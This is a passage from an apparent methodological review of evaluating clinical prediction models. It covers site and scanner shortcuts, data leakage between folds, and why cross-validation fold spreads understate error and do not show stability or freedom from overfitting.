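Shortcuts also exist within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could raise its within-hospital AUC by recognising the scanner, without being any better at detecting pneumonia.

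*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in microscope slides of tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection to which many hospitals sent tissue. For six types of cancer, a network could identify which hospital a slide came from, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998. A network that used only the patients' clinical characteristics had an AUC of 0.623, so most of the information probably came from how hospitals fix, stain and scan the tissue. The AUC stayed above 0.85 even after standard methods for evening out the colours.

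The researchers also trained networks to predict 58 features of the patients and tumours, such as mutations and cancer stage. They compared ordinary three-fold cross-validation with a version that kept all slides from the same hospital in one fold. Keeping each hospital's slides together lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. The networks seemed able to predict 56 features under ordinary cross-validation, but 20 of these were no longer detectable when each hospital's slides were kept together.

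In the most extreme case, no hospital contributes patients both with and without the outcome, so nobody can compute a within-hospital AUC. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray* (2021) describes how, for most published covid-19 models of this kind, the images of patients without covid-19 came from a collection of images of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. If the covid-19 patients are adults from elsewhere, a model can separate the two groups perfectly without learning anything about the disease.

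Newer pathology models often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on unlabelled slides. The foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, on which other teams train smaller models. *HERO* (2026) points out that if the embedding contains information about the centre, scanner or stain, every model built on it also receives that information. Embeddings often contain such information. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) reports that, on skin cancer slides from several centres, embeddings from the foundation model PLIP clustered strongly by centre, while those from another, KEEP, did so much less.

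Researchers now measure this with a robustness index, which checks whether images with similar embeddings share a biological class or a medical centre. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applies the index to ten foundation models on a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compares 20 models using a related measure, and finds that the measure correlates closely with how much models built on these foundation models rely on shortcuts.

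The damage also depends on how a team uses the embeddings. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) steadily increases the correlation between centre and diagnosis and measures how the accuracy of slide classifiers changes. Classifiers that use attention, which learns how much weight to give each part of a slide, generally kept more of their accuracy than those that combined the parts in other ways.

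### Shortcuts in health records

In health records, models can use missing data as a shortcut. Staff decide what to measure, so a missing test gives some information about what they thought of the patient. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) warns that models can learn these patterns, which may not hold when practice changes.

For example, one hospital might measure lactate in every emergency patient, while another measures it only when a doctor suspects sepsis. A missing lactate value is reassuring at the second hospital, but at the first it may just mean that a sample was lost. In the pooled data, patients with a missing value are also more likely to come from the second hospital, so the missing value can serve as a proxy for that hospital's event rate in a model.

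*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) found that missing data helped to predict bloodstream infections at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. It cautions that this holds only if the reasons for missing data stay the same. If managers began to require nurses to tick a box for every routine check, for instance, an unticked box would no longer mean what it did.

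Staff activity can be just as informative. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations. Models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to published results for models that used full records.

They also cite an evaluation of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. The updated version seems to depend much less on such signs. The range of its AUCs moved down by only 0.02 in a similar test, which used only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.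 Yang and colleagues note that such cut-offs also change which patients remain in the analysis, so clinical judgement may not explain the whole drop.

The usual checks for leakage don't catch this, because a test order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction. The model may still do worse in a hospital where staff order the same tests later or for different reasons.

### Leakage between folds

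Repeat patients are a common cause of leakage. In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset of 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients, many of whom had several X-rays. Each patient had one set of health-record values and one set of diagnoses, and both were copied to all of that patient's X-rays.

When the researchers shuffled the X-rays into folds, models that used only the health-record values had an average AUC of 0.960 ± 0.005 over eight diagnoses. When they kept each patient's X-rays in the same fold, the average was 0.592 ± 0.017. The misleadingly high AUC also varied less between folds. In the shuffled folds, a lookup table that copied the diagnosis from a training X-ray with identical health-record values did almost as well as the best models.

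Repeat patients don't always cause such a severe leak. When the researchers used labels taken from each X-ray's own report, shuffling made little difference to the results. The leak was severe in the earlier case because the predictors and the outcome were both exact copies.

Holding out a hospital doesn't always keep its patients out of the training data. If a patient transfers from hospital A to hospital B, both hospitals may have a record of the same illness, often under different patient numbers. A fold that holds out B then tests the model on a patient whose record from A was in the training data. The same recording can also appear more than once in public data. Leinonen and colleagues found 132 ECGs with exact duplicates in one of their five sources, but they couldn't check the other four for repeat patients because those had no patient identifiers. They also merged databases that came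 from the same place, so that one hospital couldn't appear as two sources.

Another cause is preparing the data before splitting them, because steps such as rescaling predictors and filling in missing values then use the test patients' data too. Rescaling too early does little harm in large shuffled folds, because the training average and the overall average are nearly the same.

Adjusting the data before splitting it matters more when a whole hospital is held out. Suppose five hospitals have an average lactate of 2 and a sixth has an average of 3 because its analyser reads higher. If the team subtracts each hospital's average before splitting, the difference disappears. Batch correction, which makes the hospitals' data more alike, has the same effect. The test score then applies only to new hospitals that first collect enough data to make the same correction. Some correction methods also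 use the outcome, which a new hospital doesn't know in advance.

Pretraining can also cause leakage. Bui and colleagues found that RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays, had been trained on 96.6% of their images. That training didn't use diagnoses, and the researchers couldn't determine how much the overlap helped the model. A similar overlap could mean that a "held-out" hospital is not entirely new to a model.

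### Checking whether a model recognises hospitals

One check is to train a classifier to name the hospital. Leinonen and colleagues did this with 103,438 ECGs from five sources, using 70% for training and 30% for testing:

| Information given to the classifier | Share of sources named correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the largest source) | 0.424 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.625 |
| ECG, age and sex | 0.969 |
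| ECG, age, sex and diagnoses | 0.973 |

The classifier could therefore identify the source almost perfectly without being given the diagnoses. It may have relied partly on the length of the recordings rather than on the heart's activity, because the sources recorded ECGs of different lengths and the researchers padded the shorter ones with zeros. Leinonen and colleagues recommend checking for such differences as standard practice.

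High accuracy in this test shows that a shortcut is available, but the prediction model may not use it. In Zech and colleagues' dataset with equal pneumonia rates, the hospitals were presumably just as easy to recognise, but recognising them didn't help to predict pneumonia. Low accuracy doesn't rule out a problem either, because two hospitals could have identical predictors and still define the outcome differently.

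A hospital-only baseline shows how much a model could gain from the shortcut. The analyst predicts each patient's risk as the event rate of their hospital in the training folds, then computes the pooled AUC. For Zech and colleagues this was 0.861, so the network could have achieved much of its AUC of 0.931 by recognizing the hospital alone. The network's within-hospital AUCs were still well above 0.5, so the difference of 0.07 does not measure its real skill.

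The within-hospital AUC measures that skill more directly and needs no new training. The analyst groups the predictions from the shuffled folds by hospital and computes an AUC for each one. If the pooled AUC is well above most of these values, it is probably inflated by the model's ability to tell hospitals apart. The values will be imprecise for hospitals with few cases. Like any score from shuffled folds, the within-hospital AUC can still overestimate performance at a new hospital.

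### When using hospital information is legitimate

A team could reply that the hospital is a good predictor if the model will only serve the training hospitals. In the two-hospital example, patients at A do have a higher risk. A model that ignored the hospital and had no other predictors would predict 17.5% for everybody, which is far too low at A and far too high at B.

This reply is right about calibration. Wynants and colleagues recommend modelling the differences between centres because it gives better-calibrated predictions within each centre, where doctors make their decisions. Of the 50 multicentre studies of cardiovascular prediction models they reviewed, 39 did not account for these differences in the analysis.

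The right AUC to use depends on how the hospitals use the model. If one specialist team covers both A and B, it needs to rank patients across hospitals, and the pooled AUC measures how well the model does that. Doctors who choose only among patients at A need the within-hospital AUC.

Entering the hospital as an explicit predictor is also safer than letting a network infer it from a scanner mark. If A replaces its scanner, the explicit variable stays the same, but a network that relied on the old scanner's marks may start to give A's patients the wrong risks. An explicit variable is also easier to handle if another hospital later adopts the model. Wynants and colleagues suggest starting with the average centre effect there and then updating the model with local data.

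## What does the spread of scores between folds measure?

The team with the invented sepsis model reported an AUC of 0.90 ± 0.01, where 0.01 is the fold spread, the standard deviation of the five fold scores. The fold spread shows only how much the five scores differ from each other, which depends largely on how many patients each fold contains. It is not the margin of error of the 0.90, because anything that raises or lowers all five scores together adds to the error of the average without adding to the spread.

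### The parts of a fold's score

The AUC in one shuffled fold is the sum of four parts:

- **Expected score:** the average that the same procedure would get over many datasets from the same hospitals.
- **Shared error:** the luck of this particular dataset. If the 6,000 patients happen to be unusually easy to rank, all five scores will be too high.
- **Model differences:** each fold has its own temporary model, and some of these models are slightly better than others.
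- **Sampling error:** the 1,200 test patients in one fold may be easier or harder to rank than those in another.

The spread of scores between folds comes almost entirely from sampling error and differences between the models trained for each fold. Differences between hospitals add very little, because shuffling gives every fold nearly the same mix of hospitals.

Differences between the temporary models are usually small too, because the models train on mostly the same patients. With five folds, any two training sets share three of their four folds, or 3,600 of 4,800 patients (75%). With ten folds, they share eight of their nine folds (89%).

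### How much spread sampling error produces

A benchmark for the fold spread is the standard error of the AUC for one fixed model on one fold's test patients. The usual formula is one that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982:

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀)

Here A is the AUC, n₁ is the number of test patients with the outcome, and n₀ is the number without it. Q₁ is the chance that two random patients with the outcome both get a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Q₂ is the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than two random patients without it. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ by A/(2 − A) and Q₂ by 2A²/(1 + A).

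For an AUC of 0.85 in a fold with 100 events and 900 non-events, Q₁ is 0.739 and Q₂ is 0.781. The standard error is then about 0.025. If 10% of patients have the outcome, it changes with the size of the fold as follows:

| Patients in the fold | Patients with the outcome | Standard error of an AUC of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.078 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.008 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.002 |

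With a hundred times as many patients, the standard error is a tenth as large. If two models both have an AUC of 0.85, a team with 500 patients in five folds should expect a spread of about 0.08 from sampling error alone, while a team with 50,000 should expect about 0.008. The smaller spread may be due only to the larger dataset.

When the outcome is rare, the standard error depends mostly on the number of patients who have the outcome. Doubling the non-events from 900 to 1,800 barely changes the standard error, but doubling the events from 100 to 200 lowers it from 0.025 to 0.018.

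The spread also depends on the number of folds. With ten folds instead of five, each fold has half as many patients, so its sampling error is about 1.4 times as large. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) found in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models* that accuracy on the same brain scans varied more between folds with 50 folds than with 2.

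If 10% of the patients in the sepsis example have sepsis, each fold has 120 events and 1,080 non-events, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.019 for an AUC of 0.90. The reported spread of 0.01 is about half of that. Chance could explain the difference, because a standard deviation calculated from five numbers is very imprecise. If the true value were 0.019, a team would see 0.01 or less about one time in ten. The spread of five fold scores has a 95% chance of falling between about 0.35 and 1.7 times its true value, so a spread of 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for another is weak evidence of any difference between them.

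### Why the spread understates the error of the average

Analysts often divide the spread of the fold scores by √K, where K is the number of folds, to get a standard error for the average score. This would be right if the fold scores were independent. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) explains that they aren't, because the training sets largely overlap and a patient in one model's test set is in another model's training set.

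Imagine repeating the whole study many times with new patients from the same hospitals. Let V be the variance of one fold's score over these repetitions, and ρ the correlation between the scores of two folds in the same study. Then:

average observed variance between folds = V(1 − ρ)

true variance of the average score = V[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

A positive ρ therefore makes the observed spread too small and the error of the average larger than an estimate based on the spread. Averaging over more folds shrinks the (1 − ρ)/K term but not the ρ term, which comes from the shared error.

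For example, suppose a single fold's score has a true standard deviation of 0.03, the correlation between fold scores is ρ = 0.3, and there are K = 5 folds. The observed spread will be about 0.025, and dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of 0.011. The true standard error is 0.020, so a 95% interval based on 0.011 would be ± 0.022 instead of ± 0.039.

The team can't correct this by working backwards from the observed spread, because different correlations can produce the same spread:

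| Observed spread | Correlation ρ | True standard deviation of one fold's score | True standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| 0.025 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.033 |

The five scores give an average and a spread, but there are three unknowns: the expected score, V and ρ.

### Why no unbiased variance estimator exists

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that this problem remains even if the analyst uses every patient's individual error instead of just the fold scores. Their theorem covers scores that are averages over patients, such as the squared error or the share of wrong predictions. With n patients in folds of m, the variance of the cross-validated average is:

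Var = σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

This follows from counting pairs of errors, because the variance of an average of n errors is the average covariance over all n² ordered pairs.

- **σ²/n:** σ² is the variance of a single patient's error. If all errors were independent, this would be the whole variance.
- **(m − 1)ω/n:** ω is the covariance between the errors of two patients in the same fold. Both predictions come from the same temporary model, so if that model is poor, both errors tend to be large. Each patient shares a fold with m − 1 others.
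- **(n − m)γ/n:** γ is the covariance between the errors of two patients in different folds. Their predictions come from different models, but these models have training patients in common, and each patient helped to train the model that was used on the other. Each patient has n − m such partners.

With 6,000 patients in five folds, σ² is multiplied by 1/6,000, ω by about 0.2 and γ by 0.8. A γ only 1/4,800 as large as σ² therefore contributes as much to the variance as σ² does.

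The proof that no estimator is unbiased for every possible dataset and algorithm goes like this:

1. The variance is made of covariances, so an unbiased estimator has to be built from products of two errors.
2. The data provide three averages of such products: over each error times itself, over pairs in the same fold, and over pairs in different folds. Their expected values are σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², where μ is the expected error.
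3. To get the right amounts of σ², ω and γ, the estimator has to give these averages the weights 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n.
4. These weights add up to 1, so the estimator also contains μ². To remove μ², they would have to add up to 0.

Subtracting the square of the observed average doesn't solve this, because the weighted sum in step 3 equals that square and the result would be zero for every dataset.

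The theorem doesn't rule out good estimates under extra assumptions. If γ were known to be zero, the weight on pairs from different folds could take any value, and an unbiased estimator would exist. But γ isn't zero in ordinary cross-validation. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that γ isn't zero even with two folds, where the training sets don't overlap, because each half of the data trains the model tested on the other half.

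How much γ contributes to the variance depends on the data and the algorithm. In their simulations of linear regression with 30 predictors and ten folds, γ contributed a lot in small samples. In large samples, σ² accounted for most of the variance because the temporary models were nearly the same. When about 5% of the data points came from a much more spread-out distribution, γ contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 training points per predictor.

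### Why repeating the cross-validation doesn't help

Repeating cross-validation with new shuffles makes the average more stable, but every repetition uses the same 6,000 patients, so the shared error remains. Bengio and Grandvalet note that an analyst would need independent sets of errors to estimate the variance, and repeated splits don't supply them.

Repeating cross-validation makes the estimated standard error less accurate if the analyst treats the scores as independent. Suppose a team repeats five-fold cross-validation 60 times, and any two of the 300 scores have a correlation of 0.3. (This is a simplification, because the correlation between repetitions would differ from the correlation within one.) If each score has a standard deviation of 0.03, as before, dividing the spread among the scores by √300 gives a standard error of 0.0014. The true standard error is 0.016, more than eleven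 times as large.

### How common the mistake is

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured how often researchers treat folds as independent when they test whether one model is better than another. These tests use the difference between the two models' scores in each fold, and the differences are correlated for the same reasons that the scores are.

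In May 2026, they reported on a search of journals with an impact factor of at least 15, covering June 2020 to June 2025. They narrowed the results down as follows:

| Stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,400 |
| Compared the performance of models | 1,875 |
| Clearly reported a test or confidence interval for the comparison | 867 |
| Clearly based it on values from the test folds | 265 |
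| Included in the analysis | 210 |

The last step removed 54 studies that reported only confidence intervals and one whose test was invalid for another reason. Of the remaining 210 studies, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds. Four of the other six used the Nadeau-Bengio correction, described below. The 97% applies only to studies that described their methods clearly enough to check, a small fraction of the 1,875 that compared models.

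Zeng and colleagues then simulated how often such tests find a difference that doesn't exist. They made two copies of a dataset, scrambled the same share of the outcome labels in each, choosing the labels independently, and applied the same algorithm to both copies. Neither model was expected to do better, so a test at the 5% level should have found a significant difference at most 5% of the time. They ran this in 420 scenarios using digit images, brain scans, forest data and metabolic pathways.

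With one round of ten-fold cross-validation, the usual tests found a significant difference in about 19% of cases on average. With 30 rounds, they did so in 77%, and the rate rises towards 100% with further repetition. Two equally good procedures will almost always differ slightly on any one dataset. Repetition measures this chance difference more precisely, and the tests treat the extra scores as if they came from new patients.

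A study that used an invalid test may still have reached the right conclusion, since a large difference can also be significant under a valid test. Zeng and colleagues also stress that the correlation between folds affects the estimated uncertainty, not the average score.

Jafrasteh and colleagues show how much this lets researchers choose a convenient result. They built pairs of models by adding a random vector to a fitted model's coefficients and subtracting the same vector, so neither model had a better algorithm. They then drew samples of 500 boys and 500 girls from data on the brain scans of 11,725 children. In these samples, repeating the cross-validation ten times instead of once raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average. They also compared five ordinary algorithms using 100 combinations of test, number of folds and number of repetitions. On the children's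 scans, every pair of algorithms differed significantly in at least one combination but not in all 100.

### Better intervals and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to assume a value for ρ. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, criticised common tests for ignoring the variation that comes from the choice of training set. Their correction sets ρ equal to the share of the data in each test fold. If S² is the observed variance of J fold scores, or of J differences between two models, the squared standard error changes from S²/J to:

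S²(1/J + n_test/n_train)

With five folds, ρ is assumed to be 0.2 and n_test/n_train is 1/4. In the earlier example, this raises the standard error from 0.011 to 0.017, which is still below the true 0.020 because the true ρ was 0.3. Unlike the naive standard error, the corrected one doesn't approach zero with repetition, because the 1/4 term stays the same as J grows.

The correction needs no new computation, but ρ may not have the assumed value. In Zeng and colleagues' main simulations, the correction's false-positive rate was clearly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with repeated five-fold cross-validation, and in 44% with ten-fold. In a different set of simulations, it controlled false positives properly. Some researchers also misapply the correction by first averaging the fold scores within each repetition. These averages are more strongly correlated than single fold scores, so the correction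 is too small.

Nested cross-validation, which Bates and colleagues propose, measures the error of cross-validation directly. (Many authors use the same name for choosing a model's settings inside each training set, which is a different procedure.) It works as follows:

1. Set one fold aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the other folds, which gives an estimated error.
2. Train a model on all of those other folds and measure its error on the fold that was set aside.
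3. Square the difference between the two errors. This reflects both the mistake made by cross-validation and the sampling error in the fold that was set aside.
4. Estimate that sampling error from the variation between the patients in the fold, and subtract it.
5. Repeat for every fold and many random shuffles, then average.

The result is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation on a slightly smaller dataset. The analyst then rescales this estimate to the full dataset size. This doesn't contradict Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem, because the estimate uses more than the errors from a single cross-validation.

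In one simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 predictors, naive intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65. Bates and colleagues compared the two kinds of interval in other simulations, where both should again miss the fitted model's true error 10% of the time:

| Model and data | Naive interval misses | Nested interval misses | Width of nested interval relative to naive |
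|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 observations, 20 predictors | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 200 observations, 1,000 predictors | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 90 observations, 1,000 correlated predictors | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |
| Sparse linear regression, 100 observations, 500 predictors | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |

"Sparse" methods keep only some of the predictors. The nested intervals came much closer to 10%, but they used 200 random splits, which required fitting thousands of models. The naive intervals also improve with more data. For ordinary linear regression with 20 predictors, their coverage was poor until the sample reached about 400. The correlation between folds is therefore probably a minor problem for a regression with 15 predictors and 6,000 patients.

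These simulations used squared errors and wrong predictions, not AUCs. For the cross-validated AUC, Bates and colleagues cite standard errors from LeDell and colleagues and from Benkeser and colleagues. These standard errors become accurate as the sample grows.

Zeng and colleagues' own remedy is the SHARP ("split-half repeated") test, which compares two models. It randomly splits the patients into two halves and runs a separate cross-validation in each, giving one average difference between the models per half. The halves share no patients, so their results are independent, and the gap between them reflects the full variance V. The analyst then repeats this with new random halves. Results from different repetitions are correlated, and comparing their variation with V gives an estimate of ρ.

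SHARP kept false positives near 5% in nearly all 420 scenarios, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time. It detected real differences about as often as the Nadeau-Bengio correction, or slightly more often. SHARP assumes that all pairs of results from different repetitions have the same correlation. It also tests models trained on less than half of the data. With 6,000 patients and five folds, each temporary model would train on 2,400 patients instead of 4,800, which could change the result of the comparison if one of the models benefits more from extra data. Zeng and colleagues suggest the Nadeau-Bengio correction for small samples.

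### Stability and covariance in recent theory

To study when the correlation between folds is large enough to matter, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, split the mean squared error of cross-validation into two main parts. One is instability, which is how far the temporary models' true error is from the final model's. The other is the covariance between fold scores. More folds reduce instability, because each temporary model trains on more of the data, but they can increase the covariance. The best number of folds therefore depends on the algorithm and dataset.

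The covariance can be a problem even for a very simple model. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, analyse a rule that ignores all predictors and predicts the more common outcome in the training data for every patient. Suppose the outcome is as random as a coin toss, so the rule's true error rate is 50%, and a dataset has 50 patients with the outcome and 50 without it. Leaving out a patient with the outcome leaves 49 with it and 50 without it, so the rule wrongly predicts "no outcome" for that patient. The rule is also wrong when the patient left out did not have the outcome. Leave-one-out cross-validation therefore gives an error rate of 100% in this dataset, and the spread of scores between folds is zero.

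For this rule, Nachum and colleagues show that the mean squared error of cross-validation with k folds is proportional to √k/n, whereas testing on n completely new patients would give an error proportional to 1/n. They also prove that, for any algorithm that minimises the number of wrong predictions on its training data, there are datasets for which the mean squared error of cross-validation is at least on the order of √k/n. This is a worst case, and the error may be much smaller on a typical clinical dataset.

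Comparing two models can be harder than assessing one. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2026) studies the lasso, a regression method that drops weak predictors. An interval for the error of one lasso model becomes accurate as the sample grows, because replacing one training patient hardly affects the model's errors. But an interval for the difference in error between two lasso models with slightly different settings can fail at any sample size. The two models make nearly the same predictions, so the difference in their errors varies little from patient to patient. The effect of changing the training data shrinks more slowly than this variation, and the usual interval doesn't account for it.

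### The same mix of hospitals

All of these methods treat patients as independent draws from one population. With shuffled folds, that population is the mix of patients at the training hospitals, so even a perfectly corrected interval around the sepsis model's AUC of 0.90 would apply only to new patients from the same six hospitals.

Zeng and colleagues recommend more than five datasets for a formal test across populations and warn that such a test has little power with fewer than ten.

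## Does a small spread show that a model is stable or not overfitted?

A small spread in scores across folds shows that the average score doesn't depend much on which patients fell into which fold. It doesn't show that the model is free of overfitting, that a patient would get a similar predicted risk if the team retrained the model, or that the model works equally well in different hospitals, though researchers often draw these conclusions from it.

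### The claim in published papers

In *Interpretable Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Prediction*, Netayawijit, Chansanam and Sorn-In (2025) reported a random forest with a cross-validated accuracy of 96.9% ± 0.3%. The coefficient of variation, which is the spread divided by the average, was 0.31%. They interpreted this as "minimal variance and strong generalization capability" and took the low variance as a sign of minimal overfitting. The model used 1,500 records from a public dataset that they describe as synthetic or derivative, and they warn in the abstract against treating the results as clinical performance. With 300 records per fold, sampling error alone should produce a spread of about 1 percentage point. The reported 0.3 is well below that, so some of the consistency was probably luck.

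In *A generalized heterogeneous federated model for identifying patients with postoperative progression*, Xu, Feng and colleagues made a similar claim about hospitals in December 2025. They used CT scans from four Chinese hospitals to predict whether early lung cancer would progress after surgery, and ran five-fold cross-validation separately within each hospital. The average AUCs were between 0.843 and 0.854, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.007. They wrote that these small standard deviations "further indicate the model's stability across different centers". But each standard deviation measures variation between groups of patients within one hospital, not between hospitals. The average AUCs were similar across the four hospitals, but all four had supplied training data.

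The spreads are also suspiciously small. At the smallest hospital, the cancer progressed in 16 of 108 patients, or about three per fold. The standard error of an AUC from such a fold is about 0.15, roughly twenty times the reported spread of 0.007. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC on a separate test set from the same hospital was also wide, from 0.70 to almost 1. The gap between the standard error and the reported spread is a reason to check how the scores were calculated.

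In *Predicting progression events in multiple myeloma from routine blood work*, Ferle, Grieb and colleagues (2025) trained models that recognise when multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, is getting worse. The AUC over five folds was 0.88 ± 0.01. They correctly concluded from the "very low variance" that the models depend little on how the data are divided. They also concluded that the models "can generalize well to new data", which doesn't follow from the low variance.

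The researchers had better evidence for that second conclusion, because they also tested the models on 504 patients from a separate German study, where the AUC was 0.87. When predicting progression three months ahead, the system caught 72% of cases in the German study, compared with 78% in cross-validation, and correctly ruled out progression in 59% of the other patients, compared with 66%. So the ranking of patients held up well and the alarms became somewhat less accurate, but neither result could have been predicted from the spread across folds.

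In a fourth paper, *Risk modeling for esophageal cancer based on adaptive Lasso and Cox regression* (August 2025), Li, Han and colleagues wrote, as a general rule, that a small standard deviation over ten folds shows that a model "performs stably on different datasets". Their ten folds were all parts of one dataset, with 410 patients from a single hospital. Performance can also be consistent but poor. The blood-clotting measure that they recommend as a predictor had AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.59 for survival.

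According to Stata's manual page for *h2omlestat cvsummary*, a command that prints fold scores, "A large standard deviation can indicate overfitting". Such documentation can also easily lead readers to conclude that a small standard deviation indicates no overfitting.

### Four meanings of stability

Part of the confusion comes from the word "stable", which can refer to at least four things.

| What is supposed to be stable | How to test it | What the fold spread shows about it |
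|---|---|---|
| The average score under another split | Repeat the cross-validation with new shuffles | A small spread is good evidence |
| The fitted model when some patients are removed | Retrain without them and compare the errors on the same patients | Very little |
| One patient's predicted risk | Retrain on many resampled datasets and compare that patient's risks | Almost nothing |
| Performance across hospitals | Score hospitals separately, or hold them out | Nothing, if the folds are shuffled |

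The average score usually varies less between shuffles than the fold scores do within one shuffle. Every patient is in a test fold once per shuffle, so the average always covers the same easy and difficult patients.

The fitted model can change even when the score doesn't. Two temporary models could each be wrong about 10% of patients, but about different patients. The fold spread can't reveal this, because it compares different models on different people. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, define a measure that compares them on the same people:

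1. Train the model on all patients and record the loss for each one.
2. Remove one fold, retrain, and record the loss for every patient again, including those in the removed fold.
3. Average the absolute changes in loss over all patients.
4. Repeat for each fold and report the largest average.

They prove that, with high probability, a model's error on new patients is at most its cross-validated error plus a term that grows with this measure, plus corrections that are the same for all candidate models. Stability in this sense therefore limits how far cross-validation can understate the error. The proof assumes that all patients, old and new, are independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't cover a new hospital.

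### The same patient can get very different risks

Doctors use a model to make decisions about one patient at a time, and predictions for individuals are the hardest to stabilise. Riley and Collins (2023) demonstrated this with a simulation in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 people from a population in which half have the outcome. In each sample, they used the lasso, which drops weak predictors, to build a model from one real predictor and ten noise variables. They applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 other people.

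For 95% of the models, the average predicted risk was between about 42% and 58%. For one person whose true risk was about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. All of these models were built with the same method on data from the same population, and a real team would have published just one of them.

More data made the predictions more stable. With 385 people, the minimum sample size the researchers recommend for this example, calibration over the whole population was fairly stable, but individual people's predicted risks still varied a lot. Even with 5,000 people, the prediction for someone with a true risk of 50% could be off by about 10 percentage points.

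A team with only one dataset can estimate this instability by bootstrapping. Riley and Collins recommend drawing perhaps 1,000 random samples of the original size from the dataset, with replacement, and repeating every step of model building in each. The team then uses each new model to predict every patient's risk and compares the results with the original model's predictions. The average absolute difference summarises the instability in one number, and a plot of the predictions shows which patients it affects most.

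Retraining a neural network on the same patients can change individual patients' predicted risks, because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order in which the network processes patients. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained logistic regressions and neural networks 100 times each, varying either the training patients or only these random choices. They used simulated data and records of death within 30 days of a heart attack. With 5,000 simulated training patients, every type of model had an average accuracy between 74.0% and 74.1%, and accuracy hardly changed between retrainings.

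The neural networks' predictions for individual patients varied much more than logistic regression's. For large networks, changing only the random choices made in training could change a patient's predicted risk about as much as replacing the whole training set.

Miller and Blume also measure how often a patient's treatment decision changes between retrained models. The flip rate is the share of pairs of models that disagree about whether the patient is above the treatment threshold. If 80 of 100 models put a patient above the threshold and 20 below, 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 32%. A patient far from the threshold can have an unstable risk estimate and still get the same decision from every model.

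*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes averaging the predictions of many models trained on bootstrap samples as a standard way to reduce this variation. Averaging makes each patient's predicted risk more stable, but it can't remove an error that all the models share.

### Overfitting lowers every fold's score

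Overfitting mainly affects the level of the fold scores. The temporary models come from the same recipe and mostly the same patients, so they overfit to a similar degree, and all their scores fall by a similar amount. Two invented models illustrate this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50,000 | 500 |
| AUC on the training patients | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| AUCs in the five folds | 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.77, 0.81, 0.84, 0.91 |
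| Average | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Fold spread | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Training AUC minus average | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Model A has a small spread even though it overfits heavily. Model B has a large spread but hardly overfits. If 10% of its patients have the outcome, each fold contains only ten patients with the outcome, and sampling error alone explains the spread.

The Stata manual's claim is partly true. A model that overfits can change a lot when its training patients change, and this makes some temporary models better than others. But in small datasets, where overfitting is most likely, sampling error is usually much larger than this effect.

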